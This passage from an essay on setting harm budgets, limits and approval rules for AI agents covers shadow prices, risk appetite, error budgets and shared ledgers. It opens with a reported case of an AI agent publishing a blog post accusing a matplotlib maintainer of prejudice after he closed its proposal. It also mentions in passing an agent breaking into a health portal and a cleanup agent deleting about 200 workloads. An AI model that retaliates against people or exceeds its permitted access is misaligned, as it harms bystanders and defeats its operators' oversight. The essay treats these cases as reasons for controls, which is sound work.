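The other case concerns Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. According to Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the dispute began when an account evidently run by an AI agent proposed a small performance improvement and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused him of prejudice.

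The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it before publication. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He cites a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched them as evidence that the agent acted alone. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and the full activity logs are not public. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports the operator's account, but does not independently confirm it.

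Whoever was responsible, the post cost the operator nothing, and the harm fell on a stranger. The harm also spread when, according to an earlier post on The Shamblog, a journalist used AI to fabricate quotations in connection with the affair. A limit on the number of posts would not have caught the attack, because the operator had told the agent to blog frequently and this was one more post. The operator could instead have required a person's approval for any post about a named individual. That rule would have delayed the attack without depending on a dollar value for the damage to Shambaugh's reputation, though it wouldn't have helped if the operator had approved the post.

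### Whether the harms belong on one scale

In both cases a firm could still have invented a dollar charge, but some philosophers think certain harms have no correct dollar value.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. The usual test is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose a manager compares a leak of 400 records with an outage of 12 minutes and can't call either one worse. If they were equally bad, shortening the outage to 11 minutes would make the leak the worse of the two. If the manager still can't say the leak is worse, the two harms weren't equal, and no exchange rate describes the manager's judgement.

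An economist can reply that a true rate may exist and the manager just doesn't know it, in which case better information about what happens to leaked records would reveal it. The test can't rule this out, since ignorance and incommensurability produce the same hesitation. But the hesitation often persists when people agree on all the facts, which counts against the reply.

Raz also argues that some relationships partly consist in refusing certain exchanges. Someone who would drop a friend for enough money isn't really a friend. A doctor's duty of confidentiality may be similar, at least partly, because patients confide in a doctor on the understanding that the doctor won't sell their secrets.

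Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that things can lack a common unit and still be comparable. A day-long failure of an emergency phone line is clearly worse than one leaked mailing address, even with no exchange rate between them. For harder cases, Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". A firm setting a budget can therefore rule out the obviously bad trades without precise prices and leave the close ones to a person.

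In *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that goods are incommensurable when putting them on a single scale would misrepresent how people value them on reflection. People can still choose between such goods, and often do. But a ledger that records an exposed medical history as $10 of harm, the same as a quarter of a refund, describes the harm badly even if the number leads to the right decision.

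### What a limit gives up

The strongest reply to this argument is that separate limits still involve trade-offs. A firm that allows 50 exposed records a day could have chosen 20 or 200. By choosing 50, it accepts some leaks to get useful work done, but gives up other work to prevent more leaks.

Constrained optimisation makes the reply precise. Let x be the agent's plan for the day, V(x) the value of its work before counting any harm, and H_k(x) the expected harm of kind k. The firm wants the most valuable plan that keeps each H_k(x) at or below L_k. The standard method is to look for the plan that maximises

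V(x) − λ₁(H₁(x) − L₁) − … − λₙ(Hₙ(x) − Lₙ)

Each λ is a shadow price, the extra value the firm would get if it loosened that limit by one unit. If the agent doesn't reach a limit, the limit is slack and its shadow price is zero. The λs appear where the exchange rates did in the last section's weighted sum, so a firm that sets separate limits acts as if it had priced each harm, even if it has never discussed prices.

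Here is an invented day on which both kinds of work are plentiful.

| | Email replies | Configuration changes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved by each | $6 | $50 |
| Expected harm from each | 0.1 records | 0.25 minutes |
| Limit | 50 records | 5 minutes |
| Jobs that fit | 500 | 20 |
| Further jobs if the limit rises by one unit | 10 | 4 |
| Shadow price | $60 a record | $200 a minute |

The firm can check these prices against its managers' own estimates of harm. If they put the harm at $10 per record and $300 per minute of outage, the record limit is too strict, because allowing one more record would bring $60 of work for $10 of harm. The outage limit is too loose, because the last minute allowed brings $200 of work for $300 of harm.

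But a shadow price measures the value of the work the firm gives up, not how bad the harm is. If only 300 emails are waiting for a reply, the agent uses 30 records of its limit and the shadow price of a record falls to zero, even though a leak would still do harm. The reply does show that a limit can make the firm give up valuable work and that the firm ought to consider that loss, but not that an exposed record is worth $60 or that privacy and staff time are the same sort of good.

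Even a firm that accepts pricing has a practical reason to prefer a limit for some harms. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two for a regulator who doesn't know in advance how valuable the restricted activity will be. A cap works better when the harm from each additional unit rises faster than the value of extra activity falls. Otherwise, a price works better. A cap therefore suits an outage that becomes dangerous after ten minutes, while a price suits small refunds, where the hundredth costs the same as the first.

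### Whether a price becomes a permission

Pricing a harm might also change how people behave towards it. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait when they didn't. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre per week.

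| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after its removal | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The further rise in the last four weeks was not statistically significant.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data don't show which is right. Parents may have feared a serious penalty, such as losing their child's place, and then learned that a small fine was the worst that could happen. Or the fine may have turned a favour from the teacher into a service that parents could buy without guilt. The fine was less than the 15 to 20 shekels a babysitter earned per hour, and the researchers agree that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

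Bet On It's *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who criticised the study after looking into how it gathered its data. He found that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. A famous result therefore depends on unchecked counts at ten centres, although this doesn't show that the counts are wrong.

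*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) is a follow-up that adopts some of Rubinstein's suggestions. Gneezy and Rustichini recorded each family's lateness and obtained the managers' consent for Rubinstein to phone and question them. Six centres introduced the 10-shekel fine and four did not. As in the first study, lateness rose under the fine, but this time the further rise after the fine was removed was significant. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. The same two researchers ran both studies, so this is not an independent replication.

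Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, an independent group, got the opposite result in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* when they described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they expected to behave. Fines reduced the lateness people anticipated, and the researchers didn't find the shift in moral attitudes that the second explanation predicts. People's predictions about an imagined day-care centre are weaker evidence than their behaviour at a real one, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the effect as a general law.

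None of these studies involved an AI agent or anyone in charge of one. The person most like the parents is probably the manager who sees "400 records: $4,000, within budget" and stops asking whether the email should go out. Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation suggests making sure that the charge is never the only consequence. For example, the firm could investigate every disclosure, including those within the limit, and tell staff that remaining budget isn't approval. The firm would lose little by doing this, even if the effect doesn't apply to budgets.

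### California's two thresholds

Legislators also have to set limits on different kinds of harm, and they don't always convert them to a single unit. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, places duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as a risk that a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the harm must arise from a single incident and the dollar figure covers property.

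The word "or" keeps the casualty and dollar thresholds separate. An incident that kills 60 people qualifies even if it damages no property, and nobody has to assign a dollar value to the deaths. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft lists a threshold of more than 100 people and the same $1 billion. The later text halved the casualty threshold and kept the dollar figure, which is easy to do when no exchange rate connects them.

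The law treats a death and a serious injury alike and never adds casualties to damage, so dividing $1 billion by 50 to get a price of $20 million a person, up from $10 million in the draft, reads too much into it. Because casualties and damage aren't added, an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage reaches 90% of each threshold but crosses neither. That incident is surely worse than one with 51 serious injuries and no damage, which does qualify.

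A firm with separate limits has the same gap. The firm can close it with a rule for combinations, such as asking a person before any action that would take two ledgers above 80% of their limits. This rule needs no exchange rate between records and minutes, but it treats 80% of one limit as comparable to 80% of another.

### Combining limits with prohibitions

The strictest alternative is an absolute prohibition. It has to name an act that software or a reviewer can recognise, such as sending a medical record outside the firm. A limit of zero on expected harm would stop almost everything, because even an ordinary email has some small chance of going to the wrong person, and an agent under that limit could never send one. A ban on a named act will sometimes block a harmless case, and the firm has to accept that in advance.

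Prohibitions can also conflict. An agent might be forbidden to send customer data to a supplier and also forbidden to leave the checkout down for more than an hour. If the supplier needs a log with customer data to fix the checkout, the agent has no permitted option. If each harm had a dollar price instead, the agent could choose the less expensive one. With prohibitions it has to ask a person, so the firm needs somebody available to reply within the hour.

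Separate limits are more flexible, but each extra one gives the agent another reason to stop. If a firm has ten limits and sets each so that it is crossed on one ordinary day in 20, at least one will stop the agent on about 40% of ordinary days, assuming the crossings are independent. The firm can reduce these stops by loosening the limits, which weakens protection, or by using fewer of them.

A hybrid keeps the number down by converting only the harms for which conversion is uncontroversial. For the support agent it might look like this:

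| Harm or act | Control |
|---|---|
| Wrong refunds, discounts and return postage | One daily limit of $2,500, added in dollars |
| Customer records exposed | 50 a day, no conversion |
| Outage | 5 minutes a day, no conversion |
| Publishing a statement about a named person | A person approves each one |
| Running commands on an outside server without permission | Never |

The software checks the prohibition first, then the acts that need approval, then all the limits. Refunds, discounts and postage can share a dollar limit because the firm bears all three losses, and a dollar lost on one is as bad as a dollar lost on another. Records get their own limit because the harm falls mostly on customers and its dollar value is disputed. Outages are the hardest to classify. The firm could reasonably convert them to dollars and count them toward the shared limit if their only effect is lost sales,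 but they should have a separate limit if customers use the service to reach a doctor.

The firm also has to decide what happens when a person approves something over a limit. For example, the 400 records may be going to an auditor who is entitled to them. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, the approver creates a separate, audited allowance for that one action, and the system counts the action against it. The ordinary budget doesn't change, so the agent still has its 50 records for the rest of the day. If the firm instead raised the day's limit to 400 and the email failed to send, the agent could use the 400 for whatever it did next. The separate allowance also lets the firm see later how much exposure its managers chose to accept.

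The hybrid doesn't cover harms that nobody thought to list. Before June 2026, few firms would have written a rule about an agent breaking into a health portal to answer a research question. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system charges any action it can't identify at the highest rate among the classes it might belong to. A hybrid can adopt the same default by sending unrecognised actions to a person. This will cause many interruptions at first, but fewer as the firm adds common actions to its list.

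## Set the size and period of the limit

The support agent's limits of $2,500, 50 records and 5 minutes were arbitrary. Two established procedures can produce better numbers. Company boards set a risk appetite by starting from the losses the organisation could survive and working down to an operating limit. Engineers who run online services set error budgets by starting from how much failure their users will tolerate.

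### From what a firm could survive to what an agent may do

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, defined three terms in *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) to give banks and their supervisors a common vocabulary. Risk capacity is the most risk an institution can take before it breaches a constraint, such as its capital requirements or its obligations to customers. Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk it is willing to take within that capacity to achieve its aims. Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines and kinds of risk, in a form somebody can monitor.

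Many organisations add a step between appetite and limit, called risk tolerance, which is how far results may stray from the appetite before somebody has to act. Here are the four steps for an invented web shop whose agent issues refunds.

| Step | What the shop asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | How much could we lose in a year without breaking the terms of our bank loan? | $2 million |
| Appetite | How much are we willing to lose on wrong refunds to serve customers quickly? | $50,000 a year |
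| Tolerance | At what loss would we have to change something? | $65,000 a year |
| Limit | How much may the ledger charge the agent? | $900 a week |

Fifty-two weeks at $900 come to $46,800, which is within the appetite. Actual losses could exceed the charges by more than a third before reaching the tolerance, so the shop has some protection if its estimates are too low. The limit is tiny compared with the capacity because refunds are only one of many things that could go wrong in a year.

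For the FSB, an institution's capacity depends on its obligations to customers as well as its money, so a clinic with plenty of cash may still have very little capacity to lose patients' records.

Anyone who receives a tolerance from another department should ask what the word means there. The Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) accompanied the *Orange Book*, the British government's guide to risk management. It defines appetite as the level of risk at which an organisation aims to operate, and tolerance as the level at which it is willing to operate. Tolerance is therefore the looser of the two, as in the table. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) is a guide to fitting cybersecurity into enterprise risk management (ERM). It defines tolerance as a more specific level of risk that has to stay within the appetite, so the shop's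 tolerance could not exceed $50,000. The FSB avoids the word because authors use it differently.

The British definitions are no longer official guidance. The government deleted the note in July 2026 because it was out of date, according to govukdiff (2026), a site that tracks changes to government web pages.

### How "low appetite" becomes a number, or doesn't

Published risk appetite statements are often too general to set a limit that an agent's ledger can check charges against. ZenGRC, a software vendor, quotes one from USAID, the former American foreign aid agency, which declared a "MEDIUM risk appetite" for giving its country programmes a long-term strategic focus. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says in its *Risk Management Policy and Risk Appetite Statement* that it will avoid risks that might lead to "outcomes or negative impacts we consider to be intolerable or unacceptable".

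NIST gives invented examples of how to make such statements measurable. So does *Setting Cyber Boundaries*, from the FAIR Institute, which promotes the FAIR method of estimating losses. Even these examples need more work before they can serve as budgets.

| Source | Appetite | Measurable version | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, retailer | Minimise disruption to customer websites | Outages of up to 4 hours for no more than 5% of customers | A period, since one such outage a day would comply |
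| NIST, university | No appetite for losing sensitive data | Up to 10% of students' laptops may go missing, if none may hold sensitive data | A number for data, since the 10% counts laptops |
| FAIR Institute | Low appetite for downtime that affects customers | Under 2 hours a quarter, and over 99.95% uptime | Agreement, since 99.95% allows only about 65 minutes a quarter |
| FAIR Institute | Limit serious incidents | At most one high-severity incident involving customer data a year | A definition of high severity |

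The university's version is the most useful for data loss. The university keeps the records off the laptops, so the limit applies to something it can tolerate losing. NIST doesn't try to calculate an acceptable number of lost records.

A firm can calculate a limit, but the evidence for it may not exist. Suppose a firm says it has a low appetite for data loss. Its directors can't turn "low" into a figure, but when asked about a particular incident, they say they would accept an agent sending one customer's file to the wrong person once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. If the chance of a mistake is 1 in 20,000 for each email with an attachment, the limit is 0.2 × 20,000 = 4,000 such emails a year.

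The weak point is the error rate of 1 in 20,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, the firm would need about 60,000 emails without a mistake, which would take 15 years at 4,000 a year. The firm would do better to follow the university's example. It could block any attachment with more than 50 customers' records, which limits the damage from a single email whatever the error rate, and then set a budget in records.

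### Impact tolerances

UK financial regulators require another kind of limit, on disruption. Banks, insurers and some other firms must identify their important business services, such as card payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. This is the most disruption the service may suffer before the harm becomes intolerable, and it must include a length of time. Firms must assume the disruption has already happened, so they can't argue that a failure is too unlikely to matter. Since March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within their impact tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

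A firm needs both an impact tolerance, which limits each disruption, and a budget, which limits the total over a period. Twelve five-minute outages use as much of a budget as one hour-long outage, but only the long one might leave people unable to pay their rent on time.

The impact tolerance helps to decide which actions an agent shouldn't take alone. If card payments have an impact tolerance of four hours and restoring the payment database from a backup takes six, a person should approve any change that could make a restoration necessary. As with the rare $50 million loss in the last section, a charge based only on expected loss might let the change through.

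### Error budgets

A service's reliability target, or service level objective (SLO), is the share of the time or of requests for which it should work. The error budget is whatever remains. A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows

0.1% × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes

of complete failure. Partial failures count in proportion. Tipton and Bramley, two engineers at Google, work through several hypothetical outages in *Applying the Escalation Policy* (2018). In one of them, half of all requests fail for an hour, which uses 30 minutes, or about 70% of the budget.

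An agent can't have all 43.2 minutes, because the service would sometimes fail even if the agent did nothing. Tipton and Bramley assume that ordinary background errors use half the budget. That leaves 21.6 minutes, and if the owners give the agent a quarter of this, it has 5.4 minutes a month. The other 16.2 minutes cover engineers' changes and unexpected faults. The choice of a quarter is a judgement. If several agents work on the service, someone has to divide the 5.4 minutes among them.

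If each restart takes the service down for 2 minutes, the agent can restart it twice a month. A third restart would bring the total to 6 minutes, so the agent has to ask first.

The 5.4 minutes fits the rule S + c ≤ L, but engineers normally enforce an error budget by adding up failures after they happen, so a service can exceed it by any amount before anyone responds. The method is useful for choosing an agent's limit, but the agent still needs software that checks each charge in advance.

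#### Burn rate

Burn rate measures how fast a service is using its budget:

burn rate = actual failure rate ÷ failure rate the target allows

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts as long as the period. Tipton and Bramley describe a fault that makes 0.15% of requests fail when the target allows 0.1%, and nobody can find the cause. The burn rate is 1.5, so a 30-day budget lasts 20 days.

In that example, a 7-day budget runs out after about five days, and the engineer on duty gets a notification. The developers join in two days later. When the 30-day budget runs out on day 20, the engineers block new releases, and when a 90-day budget runs out on day 60, they ask senior executives for more staff. Using several periods lets them respond early without blocking releases over a brief fault.

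Burn rate would work the same way for an agent whose mistakes gradually become more common, perhaps because a supplier has changed the format of its invoices. It is much less useful for a sudden failure. Malhotra's cleanup agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds. Against the earlier limit of 30 an hour, that is a burn rate of about 270, and the hour's budget would have run out in under 14 seconds. An engineer could not have responded to an alert in time, but a check before each deletion could have stopped the agent.

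### What stops when the budget is empty

In *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), Thurgood, also at Google, gives a template for an imaginary game service. If the service has overspent its budget in the past four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases except the most urgent fixes and security patches. The freeze lasts until the service is back within its target. It covers changes because they cause roughly 70% of the outages. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must produce a written analysis of what went wrong (a postmortem) that includes at least one top-priority fix. If people disagree about the calculation or the response, the chief technology officer decides.

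Tipton and Bramley are more lenient. The hour-long outage leaves the 30-day budget empty, but they let releases continue if the engineers know the cause and think it unlikely to recur. Google engineers published both documents in February 2018, so even at Google an empty budget didn't have a single agreed meaning.

GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets*, a policy for its own product, sets a target of 99.95% over 28 days, which allows an error budget of about 20 minutes. A team that exceeds its budget must commit to improving reliability, and new features become a lower priority but don't stop. If a team exceeds its budget three months in a row, GitLab may restrict its feature work further. Teams can ask for a temporary exception if they give a reason and a review date. One group had a lower target of 99.79%, which allows about 85 minutes, with a review due in April 2026.

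All these policies restrict changes while the service keeps running, and an agent's outage budget needs to work similarly. When the budget is empty, the agent shouldn't begin another restart or configuration change. It should still be able to read logs, call a person and finish or reverse anything it has already begun, because stopping halfway through a restart leaves the service down. The charge for a change must therefore include the downtime that reversing it would cause.

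A freeze also creates a backlog. Hilton, Warner and Bramley report in *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (2018) that when Google freezes a service over an event like Black Friday, the following week typically brings an unusual number of failures as the delayed changes go out. An agent could build up a much longer backlog overnight. When its budget refills, it should check whether each postponed action is still needed before carrying it out.

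#### How many teams enforce these policies

Many teams have reliability targets, but survey evidence doesn't show how many halt releases after missing them. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) surveyed 572 people in the industry. It found that 46% used service level objectives (SLOs), and 90% of that group took some action after missing a target. The most common response was internal action without discipline, which could mean anything from a meeting to a release freeze. More than half of those with SLOs rarely or never reviewed them, and only 12% reviewed them after overspending an error budget.

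*The SRE Report 2026* (2026), a more recent survey by Catchpoint, which sells monitoring software, found that 24% of teams used SLOs or similar budgets to detect or limit slowdowns, while 67% used dashboards or alerts. The question was narrower than McCoy and Forsgren's, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline. Only 22% of organisations modelled the cost of downtime and used the result in decisions, so most firms probably have no ready figure for what a minute of their agent's outage budget is worth.

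Enforcement should be easier with an agent, because software can block the agent's next action without anyone's agreement. People who depend on the agent's work may still press for exceptions, as GitLab's teams do.

### Microsoft's error budgets for agents

Microsoft's *Agent SRE* applies error budgets to agents directly. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the discipline that error budgets come from. The software is a public preview, so Microsoft may still change it. It tracks seven indicators:

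| Indicator | Example target |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 99.5% |
| Correct choice of tool | 99.9% |
| Response time | Under 5 seconds for 95% of single steps |
| Running cost per task | Under $0.50 on average |
| Compliance with policy | 100% |
| Length of a chain of delegation between agents | At most 3 |
| Factual errors | Under 1% |

An example configuration has an error budget of 0.5%, sends an alert at a burn rate of 2 and pages an engineer at 10. A 30-day budget would run out in 15 days at the first rate and 3 days at the second. When the budget is empty, software called a circuit breaker cuts the agent off. Running costs have separate caps of $2 per task, $100 per day for each agent and $5,000 per month for the organisation.

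Compliance with policy is the indicator closest to safety, but it counts violations rather than their consequences. Sending one customer's address to the wrong person would count as one violation, and so would sending 100,000 addresses. An action that harms somebody without breaking a written policy would not count.

The 100% target also fits badly with the idea of a budget, because on its own it leaves an error budget of zero, which the first violation would exhaust. But Microsoft also counts every violation against the general error budget. If each violation counts as one bad event in the example configuration, an agent with 10,000 events could commit 50 violations before the budget ran out. Microsoft's sample release rules are stricter and call for withdrawing a new version after any violation.

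Another weakness of percentage budgets is that they grow with the amount of work. Under a 0.5% budget, an agent that performs 10,000 extra harmless lookups is allowed 50 more bad events, although nobody is better able to bear them. Serving more people justifies a larger budget for an online service, but an agent can enlarge its own budget by generating lookups. A limit on harm should therefore be a fixed amount, such as 50 records, even if someone first derived it from a percentage.

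### Where the analogy breaks down

Error budgets suit failed web requests because the failures are frequent, similar and mostly recoverable. Thurgood's game service receives a million requests in four weeks and is allowed to fail 1,000 of them. Those numbers are large enough for the team to tell a bad month from a normal one. A player whose request fails can usually try again.

Serious disclosures are too rare to measure in this way. The FAIR Institute's limit, for example, is one serious customer-data incident a year. If incidents happen independently, a firm with a true rate of one a year has about a 37% chance of having none in a given year and a 26% chance of having two or more. A firm with a true rate of three a year still has a 5% chance of having none. Whether a firm met the limit in a single year is therefore weak evidence of how safe its agent is.

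Disclosures also differ greatly in severity and can't be undone. McCoy and Forsgren give the example of Chubby, an internal Google service that failed so rarely that other teams built products that couldn't work without it. Now, if no real fault has brought Chubby's availability below target in a quarter, engineers take it down on purpose so that other teams don't assume it will always be available. Using up the rest of an error budget this way does little harm and teaches those teams something useful, but nobody would deliberately leak customer records to use up the rest of a monthly disclosure budget.

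The error budget works for agents that restart services, retry failed jobs or answer routine questions. For disclosure, the useful part is agreeing in advance on a limit and how to respond when it is reached, but refilling the budget each period needs a separate justification.

### Choose the period

A budget can be refilled in four common ways. A fixed period restores the full limit at a set time, such as midnight. A rolling period restores each charge a set time after it was made. Continuous refill adds to the budget steadily, up to a maximum. A lifetime limit never refills unless a person renews it. The table shows how each would work with a limit of 50 disclosed records, with the first three refilling at 50 a day.

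| Refill | Most in any 24 hours | Most in a year | Wait after using all 50 at 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed day | 100 | 18,250 | 1 hour |
| Rolling 24 hours | 50 | 18,250 | 24 hours |
| Continuous | 100 | 18,300 | 29 minutes for the first record |
| Lifetime | 50 | 50 | Until a person renews it |

If the limit is 50 records a day and the day is fixed, the agent can expose 50 records just before midnight and 50 just after. With continuous refill, it can use its full 50 at once and another 50 as they arrive over the next 24 hours. Only a rolling period holds the agent to 50 records in any 24 hours, which is how most people would understand the limit. The software then has to store the time of every charge, while continuous refill needs only the current balance and the time of the last update.

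Hilton and colleagues recommend rolling periods so that the response to an outage doesn't depend on the date. With a calendar month, a team that overspends on day 1 must stop releasing for the rest of the month, but one that overspends on day 28 may barely notice. They also suggest waiting until 20% of the budget is free before resuming. An agent with a 5.4-minute budget would wait until about 1.1 minutes were free, so that it doesn't start and stop each time an old charge expires.

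Continuous refill suits small, frequent actions whose effects soon pass, such as retrying a job. A fixed period is easiest to explain and to reconcile with accounts, so it may be good enough for refunds. However, a fixed daily limit lets an agent use two days' allowance within minutes, just before and just after midnight. This matters more for outages than for refunds, and a rolling period avoids it.

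The length of the period should depend partly on how long it takes to notice mistakes. If nobody notices wrong refunds until the end of the month, the possible loss under a daily limit is about 30 times that limit. A shorter period spreads the harm out but doesn't reduce the total unless the firm finds mistakes sooner.

#### Whether permanent harm should refill

It makes sense to refill a budget for failed requests each month, because last month's failures don't affect how many failures users can tolerate this month. The harm from a leaked medical record is permanent, so a firm that lets that budget refill has agreed to an annual rate of permanent harm. A limit of 50 records a day allows 18,250 a year, and a manager who accepts the daily figure might well reject the annual one.

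The case for refilling the budget is that the benefits of the agent's work also recur, and later mistakes usually affect different people. A lifetime limit would eventually stop even an excellent agent, just as a lifetime limit on misdirected letters would eventually stop every post office. Firms don't set lifetime limits on their employees' mistakes.

That argument is weaker when repeated harm affects the same thing. For example, the privacy loss in the health survey described earlier keeps adding up. Similarly, deleting one of three backup copies leaves two, and refilling the budget doesn't restore the third. A lifetime limit makes sense in these cases, and it should be attached to the survey or the set of backups. If it were attached to the agent, the firm would accidentally reset it whenever it installed a new version of the agent.

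For permanent harm to different people, a firm can combine a short period with a long one, so that each action must fit within both limits, for example 50 records a day and 200 a year. The daily limit stops a sudden failure. After four days at that limit, the yearly one stops the agent until a person decides whether it should continue. Tipton and Bramley similarly use budgets of 7, 30 and 90 days.

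### Set a first limit without a loss history

A firm with a new agent has no record of the agent's losses, but it can still set a reasonable first limit. The following procedure uses the web shop's refund agent as an example. The figures are invented, and each refund is charged against the budget at its expected loss.

1. Work out the ceiling from the risk appetite. For the shop this is $900 a week.
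2. Run the agent for several weeks with a person approving every refund, and record what the ledger would have charged. Suppose the weekly totals are $310, $420, $380 and $560.
3. Set the limit somewhat above ordinary use, provided that this is below the ceiling. If the weeks are alike, there is a one in five chance that the next will exceed all four, so a limit of $560 would interrupt ordinary work too often. The shop chooses $700.
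4. Work out how much the agent could lose before anyone noticed. If the shop checks refunds against returned goods once a month, a mistake could go unnoticed for up to five weeks, or $3,500 of charges.
5. Repeat the calculation with charges that are too low. If actual losses are three times the charges, $700 a week becomes $109,200 a year, far above the tolerance of $65,000.

The last step shows that the limit is safe only if the monthly check works. If the check reveals the error within five weeks and the shop corrects its charges, the extra loss is at most 5 × $1,400 = $7,000. A year of charges at the full limit brings the total to $43,400, which is within the tolerance. If nobody does the check, the shop needs a limit of about $415 a week to stay within the tolerance when losses are three times the charges.

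Ordinary use sometimes exceeds the ceiling. NIST says that when a risk exceeds a firm's tolerance, the firm can reduce the likelihood or the damage, share the risk with an insurer or contractor, ask managers to reconsider the tolerance, or avoid the activity. The shop might, for example, let the refund agent handle only refunds under $30. It shouldn't simply raise the limit to match the agent's ordinary use, because then the agent's behaviour would determine how much harm was acceptable.

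McCoy and Forsgren similarly suggest basing a reliability target on current performance only when nothing better is available, and with a plan to revisit it. The FSB also warns institutions against relying strictly on their peers' limits or defaulting to those set by regulators. A limit copied from another firm's refund agent reflects that firm's customers, error rate and bank balance.

### Revise it

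The first limit should have a review date, as GitLab's exceptions do. The shop could also apply Thurgood's 20% rule by investigating any single mistake that costs more than $140, a fifth of its weekly limit, and reviewing the limit early. It should investigate overrides too. Hilton and colleagues describe a "silver bullet", a rarely granted right to release an important feature during a freeze. Each use counts as a failure and requires a postmortem, which discourages managers from asking for one often.

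The shop has good reason to raise the limit if the agent often stops, people approve most of the refunds it was waiting to make, and the monthly check finds losses no higher than the charges. The approvals alone aren't enough evidence, because busy people approve requests without reading them. A limit the agent never reaches doesn't necessarily need lowering, since it may be meant for an unusual week.

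A clean record supports only a modest increase in the limit. After 1,000 refunds without a mistake, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, but it can't tell 0.2% from 0.02%. The record also doesn't show how much a rare mistake would cost. But one loss much larger than its charge is enough reason to lower the limit at once, because it shows that the estimates left something out.

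A new model should start again from the first limit. In Chen's live test, average losses differed widely between models under the same budget, so the old agent's record is weak evidence about its replacement. The shop can keep the $900 ceiling, which it based on how much it was willing to lose, but it needs new weeks of supervised refunds to learn what ordinary use looks like for the new model.

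## Share one limit among many agents

The $900 a week in the last section was for a single refund agent. If the web shop ran ten such agents and gave each $900, their ledgers would allow charges of $9,000 a week, although the shop is willing to lose only about $960.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe a larger version of this problem. A firm has 50 purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000, and it tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. The agents usually buy at different times and stay well within that figure. Then an alert about rising supplier prices gives all of them a good reason to buy at once. If each agent places one maximum order, the total is $2.5 million. If the firm can't recover a quarter of that, it loses $625,000, even though no agent has exceeded its own limit.

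Something similar happened in 2012 with ordinary trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. The SEC, the American market regulator, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting the findings. Old code on one of Knight's servers kept sending orders after Knight had already bought or sold the shares. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million. Some trading groups had limits on their holdings, but these didn't count outstanding orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped the orders when the account passed it. Knight also had no firm-wide limit that could block an order.

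### The Irreversibility Budget

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's Irreversibility Budget is a shared ledger that checks every action in advance. It charges each action a chosen quantile of its residual loss (the 95th percentile in their tests). In the purchasing example, the firm recovers 75% of an order's price on average, but the 95th percentile of the loss is 52% of the price. The ledger therefore charges $7,800 for a $15,000 order, although the average loss is $3,750.

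The charge has to fit in three nested ledgers: the agent's own, the one for its workflow (the group of agents doing the same job) and the organisation's. For every ledger j,

committed_j + reserved_j + c ≤ L_j

Committed charges are for completed actions. Reserved charges are for actions that the system has approved but has not yet seen completed. Knight's limits left out reserved charges. The software checks all three ledgers and reserves the charge in each one in a single indivisible step. If the action completes, the system confirms the reservation and the charge becomes committed. If it fails, the system cancels the reservation and the money becomes available again. A successful refund can also return some of the charge.

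Here is how the organisation's ledger might look late on a hypothetical day, when agents A and B each want to place a $15,000 order against the $250,000 limit.

| Step | Committed | Reserved | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either request | $236,000 | $0 | $14,000 |
| A reserves $7,800 | $236,000 | $7,800 | $6,200 |
| B asks for $7,800 and the system refuses | $236,000 | $7,800 | $6,200 |
| A's supplier has no stock, so the system cancels | $236,000 | $0 | $14,000 |
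| B asks again and reserves $7,800 | $236,000 | $7,800 | $6,200 |
| B's order goes through and the system confirms | $243,800 | $0 | $6,200 |

Without reservations, both agents could have found $14,000 left and ordered at the same moment, which would have taken the total to $251,600.

### The simulation

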